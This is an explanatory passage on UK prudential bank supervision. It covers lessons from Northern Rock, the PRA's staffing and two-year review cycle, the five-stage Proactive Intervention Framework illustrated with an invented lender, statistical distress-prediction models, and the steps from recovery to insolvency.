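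*The supervision of Northern Rock* (2008), a report by the FSA's internal auditors, describes what went wrong. The FSA had classed the bank as high-impact, yet after a formal assessment in early 2006 it allowed 36 months until the next one and decided that the bank needed no programme of remedial work. Supervisors did not have to give the panel that made such decisions any developed financial analysis. For part of the period before the run, the department in charge of Northern Rock mainly supervised insurers.

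The auditors found that too few people were directly supervising the bank, and that these supervisors had not pressed its managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed. Senior FSA staff had not properly checked the quality or frequency of this work. The FSA had also not made full use of the risk information it already had.

The table shows when the next formal review would have been due under the FSA's plan and under the PRA's two cycles.

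| Gap between formal reviews | Next review after early 2006 | Before the run of September 2007? |
|---|---|---|
| One year (the PRA's older cycle) | Early 2007 | Yes |
| Two years (the PRA's cycle for larger firms from 2026) | Early 2008 | No |
| Three years (the FSA's plan for Northern Rock) | Early 2009 | No |

On timing alone, the PRA's new cycle would also have missed the run. Even a review in early 2007 might not have helped. As late as June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own models to calculate capital requirements, and the following month the bank announced a higher dividend. Supervisors who did not think the funding model was dangerous could have met every quarter and reached the same conclusion.

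Much of the auditors' criticism concerned what the FSA failed to do between formal assessments. The PRA's two-year cycle is safer than the FSA's three-year plan mainly if supervisors keep questioning large banks between assessments, which depends on how many supervisors the PRA has.

### Who does the work

In 2025/26 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had an average of 275 full-time-equivalent staff supervising UK deposit takers, down from 287 the year before. Another 233 were risk specialists, down from 238. The PRA lists international supervision separately, in an area with 272 staff that also handles applications from new firms.

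In its business plan for 2026/27, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) counted 686 deposit-takers at the start of January 2026.

| Type of firm | Number, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credit unions | 352 |
| Banks | 284 |
| Building societies | 42 |
| Large investment firms, which do not take deposits but which the PRA includes in the total | 8 |

The team of 275 is too small to give every firm a full-time supervisor, since the credit unions and building societies alone number 394. It has to leave many firms to the software in order to have whole teams for the largest. Dividing staff by firms would give a misleading average, because the team does not cover all 284 banks and the risk specialists may also work on insurers. Some of the banks belong to foreign groups and come under international supervision.

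The PRA does not appear to publish how many of these people work on each impact category, how many hours they spend on a typical firm in each, or how many firms each category contains. Recent work by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, does not seem to provide these figures either. Outsiders can see that the PRA intends to concentrate on high-impact firms, but they cannot measure how far it does so, or whether the number of staff supervising smaller firms has fallen in recent years.

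This matters more when the PRA is cutting staff. Its budgeted headcount falls by 9%, from 1,527 in 2025/26 to 1,385 in 2026/27. The savings will help pay for new technology, including dashboards and automated analysis for supervisors. The PRA announced the cuts and the two-year cycle within a few months of each other, so it may use some of the time saved on PSMs to manage with fewer people. Sam Woods noted in the plan that his successor, Katharine Braddick, might wish to adapt it.

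The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is one of the few outside bodies that examine UK supervision in detail. Its 2016 assessment found a high degree of compliance with the Basel Core Principles, the international standards for bank supervision, along with some shortcomings. In *United Kingdom* (2022), IMF staff checked progress on those shortcomings. The IMF also recommended that the UK authorities estimate the workload they expected in core and new areas of risk, and work out how to match their staff to it within one to three years. This need not mean hiring more people. The PRA expects the results of the next assessment in mid-2027, when the IMF will be able to look at both the longer cycle and the smaller workforce.

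### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their health. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks would make closer supervision seem to cause the trouble. The best-known examples of suitable banks come from the United States.

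The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each spend extra time on the largest banks there. A bank could be among the five largest in a district of small banks, while a similar bank in a district of large banks ranked much lower. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used records of supervisors' hours to confirm that the top-ranked banks got more attention, then compared them with similar, lower-ranked banks in other districts.

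The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is good evidence for the basic idea behind impact categories, since the extra attention came from a bank's place in a ranking and still seems to have reduced risk. We can't learn much from this method about the very largest US banks, because they rank near the top wherever they are, which leaves no similar banks with a lower rank to compare them with.

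A regulator with a fixed number of staff also has to decide where one more supervisor would do the most good. Take again the very large, safe bank whose failure would cost £100 billion, and whose low risk of failing makes the expected cost £100 million. Suppose it already has 20 supervisors, and another would cut its chance of failing by only a hundredth, reducing the expected cost by £1 million. Suppose also that a small lender with no dedicated supervisor has a 2% chance of failing, at a cost of £200 million, so its expected cost is £4 million. Its first supervisor would cut the chance of failure by a quarter, which also reduces the expected cost by £1 million. The new supervisor would therefore be equally useful at either bank, even though the large bank's failure would cost 500 times as much.

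Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend (2022) examined this choice in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* by fitting an economic model to the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors worked. They too found that supervision significantly reduced risk. They also found large economies of scale, meaning that a bank twice as big did not need twice the hours. They estimate that when the Federal Reserve moved resources towards larger banks after 2008, smaller banks became riskier and average risk across all banks rose. The shift may still have been right, because an average that counts every bank equally gives no extra weight to the ones that could damage the whole economy.

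These estimates depend on the researchers' model. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021), uses something closer to an experiment. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and neighbouring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff left rather than move, and examinations became less frequent. The institutions had done nothing to cause this drop in supervision. They then took more risk than similar institutions elsewhere, and more of them failed.

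Losing most of an office's supervisors is far more drastic than holding a PSM every two years. US savings institutions in the early 1980s were also unusually tempted to gamble, because many were nearly insolvent and deposit insurance protected their savers. So the study is a poor guide to what will happen to large UK banks after 2026. It is more relevant to firms at the bottom of the scale, which already have very little contact with their supervisors.

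The PRA could run a British version of these studies. Some banks may have moved to a higher or lower category in January 2023 only because the PRA changed its method. The PRA could use its private records of categories and staff hours to check whether those banks got more or less supervision afterwards, and whether they then took more or less risk than similar banks whose category did not change.

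## Judging how close a bank is to failure

The FSA knew that Northern Rock was a high-impact bank but did not treat it as being in danger of failing. The PRA records how close a bank is to failure separately from its impact, using the five stages of the Proactive Intervention Framework. These stages have had the same names since 2013.

| Stage | Risk to the firm's viability | Condition of the firm |
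|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Normal supervision is enough |
| 2 | Moderate | Supervisors have found weaknesses in its finances, risk management or governance |
| 3 | Present unless the firm acts | Supervisors have found significant threats to its safety and soundness |
| 4 | Imminent | It may well fail to meet the Threshold Conditions, but could still recover |
| 5 | No longer in question | Resolution or winding up is under way |

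Stage 3 requires the most judgement from supervisors, because it depends on a forecast of what would happen if the bank changed nothing. Stage 4 refers to the Threshold Conditions, which require more than solvency, so a bank can reach this stage while its assets still exceed its debts. Stage 5 describes the bank's current situation, so it requires no forecast.

The PRA does not attach a probability of failure to any stage, and the risk need not rise by the same amount from one stage to the next. The published description does not require a bank to pass through every stage in turn, and a sudden run could take a bank from Stage 1 to Stage 5 within days.

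### The seven inputs

Supervisors derive the stage from seven of the nine elements in the PRA's risk framework. Two of these, external context and business risk, cover the dangers a bank faces. The other five cover its defences: capital, liquidity, operational resilience, management and governance, and risk controls. Operational resilience was not yet on the list in 2013.

External context includes weaknesses that banks share, such as an IT supplier that too many of them rely on. Supervisors draw on the work of the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that looks for risks to the whole financial system. To assess business risk, they ask whether the bank's way of making money can last.

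Supervisors assessing a bank's leadership look for a board that one person dominates, pay that rewards excessive risk, and directors whose skills have not kept up with the bank's growth. They also check whether the bank enforces its own limits on risk and whether bad news reaches the board quickly. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects directors to understand the circumstances in which their bank might fail.

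Supervisors ask whether a bank could survive a severe but plausible shock. They also ask where in the group losses would fall, because a bank's capital ratio can look healthy when its capital is in the wrong place, such as an overseas subsidiary that cannot easily send money home. On liquidity, they worry about banks that depend on a few lenders, on short-term market borrowing or on keeping a particular credit rating. On operational resilience, they ask whether the bank could restore its important services before an outage became intolerable.

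These inputs overlap. For example, if a bank's governance is significantly weak, the PRA may expect it to hold more capital by increasing its confidential PRA buffer. The PRA publishes no weights for the seven inputs and no rule for combining them, but the description of Stage 2 implies that poor governance can be enough to put a bank there, however much capital it has.

Supervisors can also miss problems. The PRA checks whether a bank's controls would prevent a fraud serious enough to threaten the bank, but it is not a fraud regulator and does not design its inspections to uncover all malpractice.

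### Ashdale's decline

Ashdale, the invented mortgage lender with £8 billion of assets, illustrates how the PRA might use these inputs to choose a stage. The PRA publishes no numerical boundaries, so the stages suggested here are illustrative. In this example, Ashdale's minimum CET1 ratio is 9.0%, or 12.5% including its buffers.

Ashdale starts at Stage 1. It reports £496 million of CET1 capital and £3.1 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 16.0%. Its controls are sound and its savers are loyal.

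The PRA then orders a skilled person report on the accuracy of Ashdale's returns. The reviewer finds that £925 million of loans reported as ordinary mortgages, with a risk weight of 35%, are loans to property developers, which should have a weight of 100%. The correction adds £601 million to risk-weighted assets, and the ratio falls to 13.4%. Ashdale has made no loss and is still above its buffers. But supervisors move it to Stage 2 because its board did not know what the bank had been lending on, and they now have to wonder what else is wrong.

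A few months later the property market weakens, and supervisors expect Ashdale to lose about £4 million a month. It has £33 million of capital above the 12.5% line, so on that forecast it will breach its buffers in the ninth month. Supervisors move it to Stage 3, although its capital ratio is still 13.4%. An extra £60 million of capital from its owners would delay the breach by 15 months, which is why the definition of Stage 3 allows for action by the bank.

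The owners do not invest, and the losses are far worse than forecast. Ashdale's capital falls to £352 million and its ratio to 9.5%. News of the losses gets out, and depositors start to withdraw 8% of their remaining money each month. Ashdale is at Stage 4, even though it still meets its minimum.

| Illustrative stage | CET1 capital | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio | What else supervisors know |
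|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | £496 million | £3.1 billion | 16.0% | Controls are sound |
| Stage 2 | £496 million | £3.7 billion | 13.4% | The bank had misreported its loans |
| Stage 3 | £496 million | £3.7 billion | 13.4% | It will breach its buffers in nine months |
| Stage 4 | £352 million | £3.7 billion | 9.5% | Deposits are leaving at 8% a month |

The withdrawals matter more than the last half percentage point of capital. If Ashdale has £7.4 billion of deposits, it will lose £592 million in the first month and £545 million in the second, together more than its £1 billion of cash and government bonds. It must then sell loans. If buyers pay 95p in the pound for its mortgages, selling £1 billion of them would cost Ashdale £50 million of capital and bring its ratio down to 9.0%. At this rate of withdrawals, its total sales would reach £1 billion during the fourth month. Real depositors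 would probably not leave this steadily once they noticed others leaving.

Given the same facts, another team of supervisors could have accepted the wrong risk weights as an honest mistake and left Ashdale at Stage 1. It could also have gone straight to Stage 3 because it saw a board that misunderstands its own lending as a significant threat in itself. The published definitions do not rule out either choice.

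### Why impact and resolvability stay out

Birchley is the same size as Ashdale, but it is in Category 2 rather than Category 3 because forty other firms rely on it for payments. If Birchley also had Ashdale's balance sheet, managers and depositors, it should be at the same stage, because its payments clients would make its failure more harmful but no more likely.

If supervisors let impact influence the stage, they would tend to put large banks in higher stages even when nothing was wrong. A large bank at Stage 2 might then be in trouble or just large, and a move to Stage 3 would be a weaker warning. Meanwhile, a tiny lender about to collapse could stay at a low stage because its failure would affect few people, and the FSCS would get less notice. The PRA's change from five impact categories to four in 2023 might also have changed some banks' stages even if their health had not changed.

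Including resolvability could also make a bank look healthier just as it was getting worse. The authorities prepare more thoroughly for a bank's resolution as it approaches failure. If that preparation lowered the bank's stage, supervisors might ease the pressure on its managers.

The separation is not perfect. Large depositors who think the authorities could not handle a bank's failure may leave sooner, which makes failure more likely. Supervisors can take this into account, but should do so under liquidity, where the withdrawals would appear. They consider the two grades together when they later decide what to do. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2013 approach document lists both stage and impact among the factors the regulator weighs before using its formal powers.

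### Who sets the stage, and when

The PRA has published little about who formally decides a bank's stage. In 2015, according to Bholat and Brookes, a senior panel decided it at the Periodic Summary Meeting, but the 2023 document does not name the person or committee responsible. Presumably the supervisors still propose a stage and their seniors accept or change it.

The rules on timing have become looser. In 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) committed to reviewing each firm's stage at least once a year, and also after any material development. In its 2023 document, the PRA says only that it updates the judgement "regularly". Now that it is moving firms to a two-year cycle, a bank with no apparent problems might go two years without a full panel discussion of its stage. That need not matter if supervisors act promptly on bad news, but the old annual minimum gave some protection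 if they had missed a problem.

The FSA kept two sets of scores for its risk assessments, as Suss and Treitel (2019) explain in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, a Bank of England staff paper. Panels that included senior managers approved the official scores at periodic reviews, and front-line supervisors entered interim scores at their own discretion. The interim scores could be up to date, but nobody had challenged them.

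### Why the stages are secret

The PRA tells a bank its impact category but does not routinely tell the bank its stage. In 2013 it would have preferred to do so, because the stage sums up what supervisors think of a firm. It did not because European law might have required a bank that knew its stage to publish it. The PRA was then discussing with the Treasury whether to seek a change in the law, so that it could tell firms their stage without the market finding out.

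The 2023 document no longer mentions European law. It gives two other reasons, which the PRA used in 2013 for not telling the market: investors and trading partners should make their own judgements about a bank, and disclosure could be destabilising in times of stress. Leaving the EU did not entirely remove the original difficulty, because UK law still generally requires listed companies to publish information that would move their share price.

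Announcing that a bank is at greater risk of failure could start a run that helps to cause the failure. Suppose £1.1 billion of Ashdale's deposits are above the FSCS limit, and the PRA announces that the bank has moved to Stage 3. Those depositors gain nothing by waiting to see whether the PRA is right. If they all leave, they take more than the bank's entire £1 billion of cash and bonds, and Ashdale may have only days to repair its capital instead of nine months.

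Letting only Stage 1 banks advertise their stage would not help either, because depositors would soon ask why the others were silent. Publication could also make supervisors more cautious about raising a bank's stage, even when they suspect a problem, because each increase might start a run and they would get the blame.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a board that does not know its bank is at Stage 3 may underestimate how worried its supervisors are. The tone of the PRA's letter may be a clue, but the bank cannot infer much from a skilled person report, because the PRA orders those at every stage. The PRA has little reason to hide the stage from directors except that they might have to disclose it or might leak it.

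People outside the PRA also cannot check its record. They would want to know how long before each failure the PRA raised the bank's stage, and how many of the banks it put at Stage 3 or 4 later recovered. In 2013 the PRA planned to publish in its annual report the number of firms at each stage, but the section on the Framework in the 2023 document has no such commitment.

Even those totals would not show whether supervisors had prevented any failures. Suppose the PRA puts 20 banks at Stage 3 over ten years and two of them fail. Supervisors may have saved the other 18, or some of those banks may never have been in danger. To find out, a researcher would need each bank's history and a record of what its supervisors did. The PRA could release such histories after, say, ten years, when few depositors would still care. Without them, outsiders learn most about the cases that went badly enough for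 an official investigation, which are not representative of all the banks that supervisors worried about.

### What statistical models add

A computer model can use the figures in a bank's returns to estimate how likely the bank is to get into trouble. US regulators have used fairly simple models of this kind. The usual approach is to train a model on banks that failed, but the UK has had too few failures for that. Even after adding bailouts, distressed mergers and emergency injections of capital, Suss and Treitel found only 21 cases since 2001.

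Suss and Treitel therefore tried to predict how supervisors would rate a bank a year later. The FSA had given each bank an overall risk score on a ten-point scale, and they counted a score of 8 or more as distress. Their data covered 170 banks and building societies from late 2006 to the end of 2012. The model used 31 figures, including measures of capital, profits, funding, growth and the state of the economy, all from a year before the score.

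The researchers compared six methods, including logistic regression and a random forest. Logistic regression, the traditional choice, gives each figure a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. A random forest, which other Bank of England researchers used on supervisors' letters, can learn how figures interact, for instance that heavy reliance on market funding is dangerous mainly when the economy is weak.

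If a model is trained on Ashdale's figures for March and tested on its figures for June, it may simply recognise Ashdale. Suss and Treitel therefore divided the banks into five groups and the quarters into five groups, and tested each model only on banks and quarters that it had not seen. They repeated the exercise ten times, which gave 250 tests of each method.

The random forest was the best single method overall. It was most likely to rank a distressed bank as riskier than a healthy one, and its predicted probabilities were closest to what happened. The table shows its errors and those of logistic regression when the alarm threshold is a 50% or 25% chance of distress.

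| Method | Alarm raised at | Distressed banks missed | Healthy banks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50% | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 20.0% | 33.2% |
| Random forest | 25% | 2.2% | 73.0% |
| Logistic regression | 25% | 6.7% | 55.5% |

At the 50% threshold, the newer method catches a few more distressed banks with almost the same number of false alarms, a useful but modest gain. At 25%, it misses very few distressed banks but flags nearly three-quarters of the healthy ones, so a supervisor who had to investigate every flagged bank would not save much time.

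False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal years. Banks were in distress in 56.7% of the observations, because the data cover the financial crisis and its aftermath. At that rate, about three in four of the random forest's alarms at the 50% threshold would be correct. If only 10 of 200 banks were in distress and the error rates stayed the same, the model would find about 8 of the 10 but also flag 64 healthy banks, so only one alarm in nine would be correct. Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch one or two more distressed banks but add 75 false alarms. The error rates might well be different in a calm period, but a model trained on a crisis may not be as useful outside one.

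The model also seems to have learned a lot about the crisis itself. Suss and Treitel calculated how much each figure changed its predictions, averaged over different combinations of the other figures. The most important was the growth of real earnings across the UK, and five of the top seven were measures of the whole economy. These help to show when banks in general are in danger, but a supervisor who already knows there is a recession needs to know which bank to worry about. The most useful figures for that included interest costs, the margin between lending and borrowing rates, and the ratio of loans to deposits.

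The larger doubt is whether supervisors' scores are the right thing to predict. A model trained on them reproduces the supervisors' mistakes as well as their insights, so if the FSA's supervisors paid too little attention to liquidity, the model may also give it too little weight. Suss and Treitel defend the scores by pointing out that the FSA had rated Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS appropriately. They found that Northern Rock was in the distressed group in the third quarter of 2007, when the run occurred. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the run began in September and a supervisor could have raised the score after it started.

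The researchers also compared supervisors' risk scores with the Z-score, a standard measure of how far a bank is from insolvency. The Z-score is the bank's return on assets plus its capital ratio, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a return of 0.4%, capital of 6.2% of assets and a standard deviation of 0.6% has a Z-score of 11, so its return would have to fall by 11 standard deviations to wipe out its capital. Banks with low Z-scores tended to get worse risk scores, but the correlation was only -0.24, so the Z-score accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk scores. Supervisors may have been using knowledge that was not in the accounts, or their scores may have been unreliable.

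*Measure for measure* (Saunders and Willison, 2021) later compared how well regulatory thresholds predict distress at large and at small UK-focused banks. *Predicting bank distress in Europe* (2025), a European Banking Authority staff paper, cites Suss and Treitel among studies that found machine learning better than traditional methods. In the UK figures, though, the choice of threshold affected the errors much more than the choice of method did.

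The PRA's description of the Framework does not mention a statistical model, and a model could not set the stage alone, because it has little information about a bank's governance or controls. It would be more useful as a second opinion. It can reassess every bank each quarter at almost no cost, and supervisors could look more closely at any bank that it rates much worse than they do. This would be especially helpful for banks that supervisors seldom meet between formal reviews. But a model that uses the same returns as supervisors can miss the same problems. At Ashdale, for example, it would have used the reported ratio of 16.0% until somebody opened the loan files.

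## Acting at each of the five stages

In its 2023 approach document, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) lists actions for each stage of the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) on two tracks. On the recovery track, the bank fixes its problems under pressure from its supervisors, while on the resolution track the PRA, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) prepare in case those fixes fail.

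The tracks run in parallel. Preparing for a failure can take weeks but a run can take days, so the authorities have to start while they still expect the bank to survive. Managers may mistake these preparations for a sign that the authorities have given up on their bank.

### Powers that do not depend on the stage

Moving a bank to a higher stage does not in itself oblige the bank to do anything. The PRA calls the actions it lists "possible supervisory actions", and says only that it "may" take many of them. It is firmer about a few, such as requiring a Stage 2 bank to correct its weaknesses over a set period and update its recovery plan. If the bank refuses, the PRA has to use its powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which are available at any stage.

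Supervisors look for cooperation first. An agreement is usually quicker than an order, and a bank has good reason to agree if it knows the PRA could compel it.

If a bank is slow to answer questions, the PRA can demand information under section 165 of the Act. It can also order a skilled person report under section 166, usually from a professional services company. The expert may look for a problem, track one that supervisors already know about, help stop a risk from growing, or work on damage already done. An order does not imply that the bank has broken a rule, although the PRA sometimes commissions a report during an enforcement investigation.

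The PRA can hire the expert itself or let the bank do it, and in both cases the report is for the PRA. An expert hired by the bank may hope for more work from the bank later, so supervisors who doubt its managers have a reason to hire the expert themselves.

The PRA also has two stronger powers, either of which can force a bank to change its business model. It can impose a requirement, such as a ban on a certain kind of lending, or vary the bank's permission, which sets out the regulated activities the bank may carry out. These are called "own-initiative" powers when the PRA uses them without an application from the bank. The PRA can also refuse a change the bank has asked for if it would make the bank less safe.

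Fines, public censure and bans on individuals are enforcement measures for breaches of the rules. They may deter other banks, but a fine reduces a weak bank's capital without fixing its problems.

The PRA may use its formal powers before it has exhausted other options. Supervisors consider a bank's stage, its impact, and how confident they are that it will do what they ask. They might therefore use a formal order to limit a Stage 2 bank with an obstructive board, but let a cooperative Stage 3 bank accept similar limits voluntarily.

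### Stage 1: preparing while the bank is healthy

A Stage 1 bank gets normal supervision, which already requires it to plan for trouble. Ashdale, the invented £8 billion mortgage lender, needs a recovery plan with several options, such as selling loans or raising money from its owners. Its board must challenge and approve the plan, and a named senior manager is responsible for it.

If Ashdale failed, the authorities' preferred strategy would probably be insolvency, which the Bank of England's *Planning to fail* describes as a likely choice for firms with assets of up to £25 billion. The FSCS would then need to know quickly how much to pay each depositor. Ashdale must therefore be able to produce a "single customer view", a file that brings together everything it owes each person. A saver with an easy-access account, a fixed-term bond and half of a joint account should appear in it once, with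 one total.

Ashdale reports a capital ratio of 16.0%, but suppose its mortgages seem to earn more interest than those of similar lenders. Its supervisors order a skilled person report on its returns, though they could also have started with a visit and a sample of loan files, which would have been cheaper. The ratio is only as reliable as the risk weights behind it, and high interest on supposedly safe loans is a reason to doubt those weights. It would therefore be a mistake to spend the time on a weaker bank instead because Ashdale reports 16.0%.

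### Stage 2: more reporting and a new recovery plan

Supervisors move Ashdale to Stage 2 after the expert finds £925 million of loans to property developers among its mortgages. At this stage the PRA watches a bank more closely and may ask for extra regular reports. The bank has to update its recovery plan and may have to start using it.

The update matters because Ashdale wrote its plan believing it had £108 million of capital above the 12.5% needed to cover its minimum and buffers. The true figure was £33 million. Ashdale would reach any warning level in the plan based on the larger figure far too late. The plan may also be nearly two years old, since the Bank of England no longer requires small banks to review theirs every year.

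The supervisors ask for monthly figures on the developers' loans and a new recovery plan within three months. They also give Ashdale six months to fix its controls and plan a second skilled person report to check the result. Corrected returns alone would not be enough to close the matter, even though 13.4% is still a comfortable ratio, because the board and the systems that produced the wrong figure would still be in place.

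On the resolution track, the Bank of England may step up its contingency planning, and the authorities may ask the FSCS to check the bank's depositor data. Suppose Ashdale has 180,000 depositors and the FSCS finds that 4% of their records, or 7,200, are too incomplete to pay from. Ashdale's staff can correct 400 a day, so the work takes 18 days, which is manageable while the bank is still open. If the work started only after the bank failed, thousands of depositors would wait longer than the seven days in which the FSCS aims to pay most people.

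### Stage 3: limits on the business

At Stage 3 the PRA may require new managers or directors, limit dividends and bonuses, restrict what the bank does, or cap the growth of its balance sheet. It may also raise the bank's capital requirements or tighten its liquidity guidelines. The bank may have to use options from its recovery plan, and the Bank of England steps up its own planning if it has not already done so.

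Most of these measures keep money in the bank or stop it from taking on more risk. A higher capital requirement works less directly, by forcing the board to raise money or shrink the bank sooner. Raising Ashdale's buffer by half a percentage point, for example, would reduce its spare capital from £33 million to about £15 million without adding to its resources.

Ashdale now expects to lose £4 million a month and, if its risk-weighted assets stay the same, to breach its buffers in the ninth month. But suppose it is also making £50 million of new loans to developers each month, with a risk weight of 100%. Its directors ask the PRA to wait for its quarterly results, due in three months, before limiting its growth.

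| Position after three months | Ashdale stops new developer loans now | Ashdale waits for the results |
|---|---|---|
| New developer loans | None | £150 million |
| CET1 capital | £484 million | £484 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | £3.70 billion | £3.85 billion |
| CET1 ratio | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Capital above the 12.5% line | £21 million | £3 million |

Waiting would use up most of the remaining spare capital, and a £5 million dividend would then take Ashdale's capital below the level its buffers require. Waiting would also leave the bank with £150 million less cash if depositors began to withdraw their money. Supervisors would learn little from the results, because a developer may not miss a payment until long after the project has gone wrong. Supervisors accept in principle that they should act early, and a paper from the BIS, an international organisation of central banks, describes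 this as a common view across countries. Acting early is harder in practice, because the next set of figures is always only a few weeks away.

An immediate limit has drawbacks too. If Ashdale stops paying for half-finished buildings, developers who would have repaid their loans may default. The supervisors therefore ask it to stop lending to new projects but keep funding those it has already agreed to finance. They also ask it to cancel its dividend and replace the head of risk.

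Ashdale's directors could also consider closing the bank while it still has £496 million of capital. The PRA prefers unimportant banks with no future to close this way, repaying or transferring their depositors before the bank becomes insolvent. Owners seldom like the idea, but at this point they might still get some money back.

### Who decides, and how a bank can object

Suppose Ashdale's board cancels the dividend but refuses to stop lending to new developers. Its supervisors then recommend a formal requirement to one of the PRA's decision-making committees. Under the PRA's statement of policy (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2024), the choice of committee depends on which of the four impact categories the firm is in and on how much the decision would affect the firm's business or the PRA's objectives.

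| Effect of the decision | Category 1 firm | Category 2 firm | Category 3 or 4 firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Prudential Regulation Committee | Supervision, Risk and Policy Committee | Supervision Assessment Panel |
| Moderate | Supervision, Risk and Policy Committee | Supervision Assessment Panel | Panel of heads of division and managers |
| Low | Supervision Assessment Panel | Panel of heads of division and managers | Panel of heads of division and managers |

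Ashdale is in Category 3, so if PRA staff expect the ban to have a significant effect, the Supervision Assessment Panel decides. For the same ban at Birchley, the Category 2 bank that handles payments for forty other firms, the decision would go one level higher. A committee usually has at least three members, and the decision-makers must include someone who did not help to gather the evidence.

If the panel agrees, Ashdale receives a supervisory notice, a formal document that sets out what the PRA has done or proposes to do. The bank normally has at least 14 days to respond, although the PRA can set a shorter period and the panel's chair can grant an extension. It can reply in writing or ask for a hearing, and may bring a lawyer. A committee at the same level then normally decides whether to issue a second notice. Ashdale can also take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, a court outside the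 PRA, even if it has not replied to the notice. For some other powers, the PRA must send a warning notice, allow at least 14 days for a response, and then send a decision notice.

The timing of a requirement can matter as much as its content. It can take effect immediately, on a set date, or only once the bank has run out of ways to challenge it. In the last case, Ashdale could keep lending £50 million a month until its challenges were over. Its supervisors recommend that the ban take effect immediately, so that it applies even while Ashdale is challenging it.

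In an emergency, two people at least as senior as the committee's members can decide without waiting for a recommendation to reach the committee. Both must agree, and at least one must not have worked on the evidence.

Banks may reasonably complain that the PRA is both accuser and judge until a case reaches the Tribunal. The committees are not independent, because everyone on them is a PRA employee apart from the non-executive members of the Prudential Regulation Committee. The process is fairer because, once a notice has gone out, the committee does not discuss the substance of the case privately with the supervisors, except in exceptional circumstances. If it does, it has to give the bank a summary and let it reply.

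The PRA generally has to publish information about a supervisory notice, but it must not if it believes publication would be unfair to the bank or endanger the safety of the firms it regulates. The danger of a run may justify withholding the information, though embarrassment normally does not.

### Stage 4: selling against the clock

The ban comes too late to prevent losses on Ashdale's existing loans. The bank has lost £144 million of capital, equal to nearly a sixth of the £925 million it lent to developers. Its ratio is 9.5%, and depositors are withdrawing 8% of their money each month.

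At Stage 4 the PRA is likely to demand larger recovery measures, and it sets a timetable for them. The bank must show that its plan is credible and will make a real difference. If it has begun to sell assets or look for a buyer for the whole firm, it must complete the sale.

Selling £1 billion of mortgages at a discount would take Ashdale almost down to its 9.0% minimum, so although asset sales can give it more time, it will survive only if somebody provides new capital or buys the bank.

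The authorities now have to finish their own preparations. The Bank of England and the FSCS confirm that the depositor data is ready. The Bank of England also expects to appoint an independent valuer, and brings in corporate finance advisers to look for suitable buyers, according to its *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026). Bidders study the failing bank through a "data room", a collection of files on its loans, deposits, contracts, staff and computer systems.

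Ashdale may already have a data room and a list of interested buyers from trying to sell itself. If the Bank of England took over the sale, it would use as much of this work as it could. Ashdale's shareholders can reject an offer in an ordinary sale, but the Bank of England does not need their consent to transfer a failed bank.

Suppose one buyer asks for six weeks of exclusive talks. It would be risky to agree and pause the preparations for failure, even though they might leak and scare the buyer away. If depositors keep leaving at the same rate, Ashdale will have paid out about £800 million by the end of the six weeks, leaving £200 million of its original £1 billion of cash and bonds, enough for about 11 more days. If the buyer then withdrew, nobody else would have time to study the bank.

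The supervisors instead insist on at least two bidders and ask for binding offers within three weeks, while preparations for insolvency continue. With so little time, bidders who cannot check the loans properly may offer less, attach conditions or drop out. A four-week deadline would also be defensible, particularly if Ashdale could borrow from the Bank of England against its mortgages in the meantime.

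Secrecy is another difficulty, because a listed company must usually disclose that it is looking for a rescuer. It can delay disclosure to protect its legitimate interests if it can keep the information confidential and the delay is unlikely to mislead the public. It can also delay disclosure to preserve financial stability, but only with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

### Stage 5: the hand-over

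After three weeks, both bidders have seen the developers' loans and withdrawn. Ashdale still has about £590 million in cash and bonds, and on paper its assets are worth more than its debts. Its directors ask for another month.

The Bank of England (2023) explains that resolution can begin before a bank becomes insolvent if two conditions are met. First, the bank must be failing or likely to fail, which includes being likely to breach the Threshold Conditions seriously enough to lose its permission. The PRA decides this after consulting the Bank of England as resolution authority. Second, there must be no reasonable likelihood that other action will save the bank. The Bank of England decides this after consulting the PRA, the FCA and the Treasury, and must ignore any special help from public funds when doing so.

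Responsibility therefore passes between two parts of the same institution. Splitting the decision still has some value, because supervisors who have spent a year trying to save a bank may be reluctant to admit they have failed.

The Bank of England must also apply a public interest test before using its resolution powers. It has to consider whether insolvency would meet the legal objectives of resolution equally well, including keeping essential services going and protecting public funds. For Ashdale, insolvency probably would. Most of the bank's customers are savers who can put their money elsewhere, and the borrowers can go on repaying their mortgages to a liquidator or a new owner.

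Ashdale therefore enters the bank insolvency procedure, which requires a bank to be insolvent or likely to become unable to pay its debts. Ashdale qualifies because its depositors are leaving and it has no buyer. The liquidator must deal with the insured depositors before seeking the best result for creditors as a whole.

The FSCS needs a great deal of money quickly, but it may get most of it back. Suppose Ashdale has assets with a book value of £7.4 billion and £7 billion of deposits, of which £6.2 billion is insured. The FSCS pays the £6.2 billion and takes over those depositors' claims, which rank near the front of the queue for repayment. Ignoring the liquidator's costs and other debts that rank as high, it will lose money only if the assets sell for at least 16% less than their book value. People with savings above the insured limit come next in the queue, and begin to lose money if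 the assets sell for about 5% less. Each week of delay would have let some of them withdraw all their money, leaving the others with a larger share of any losses.

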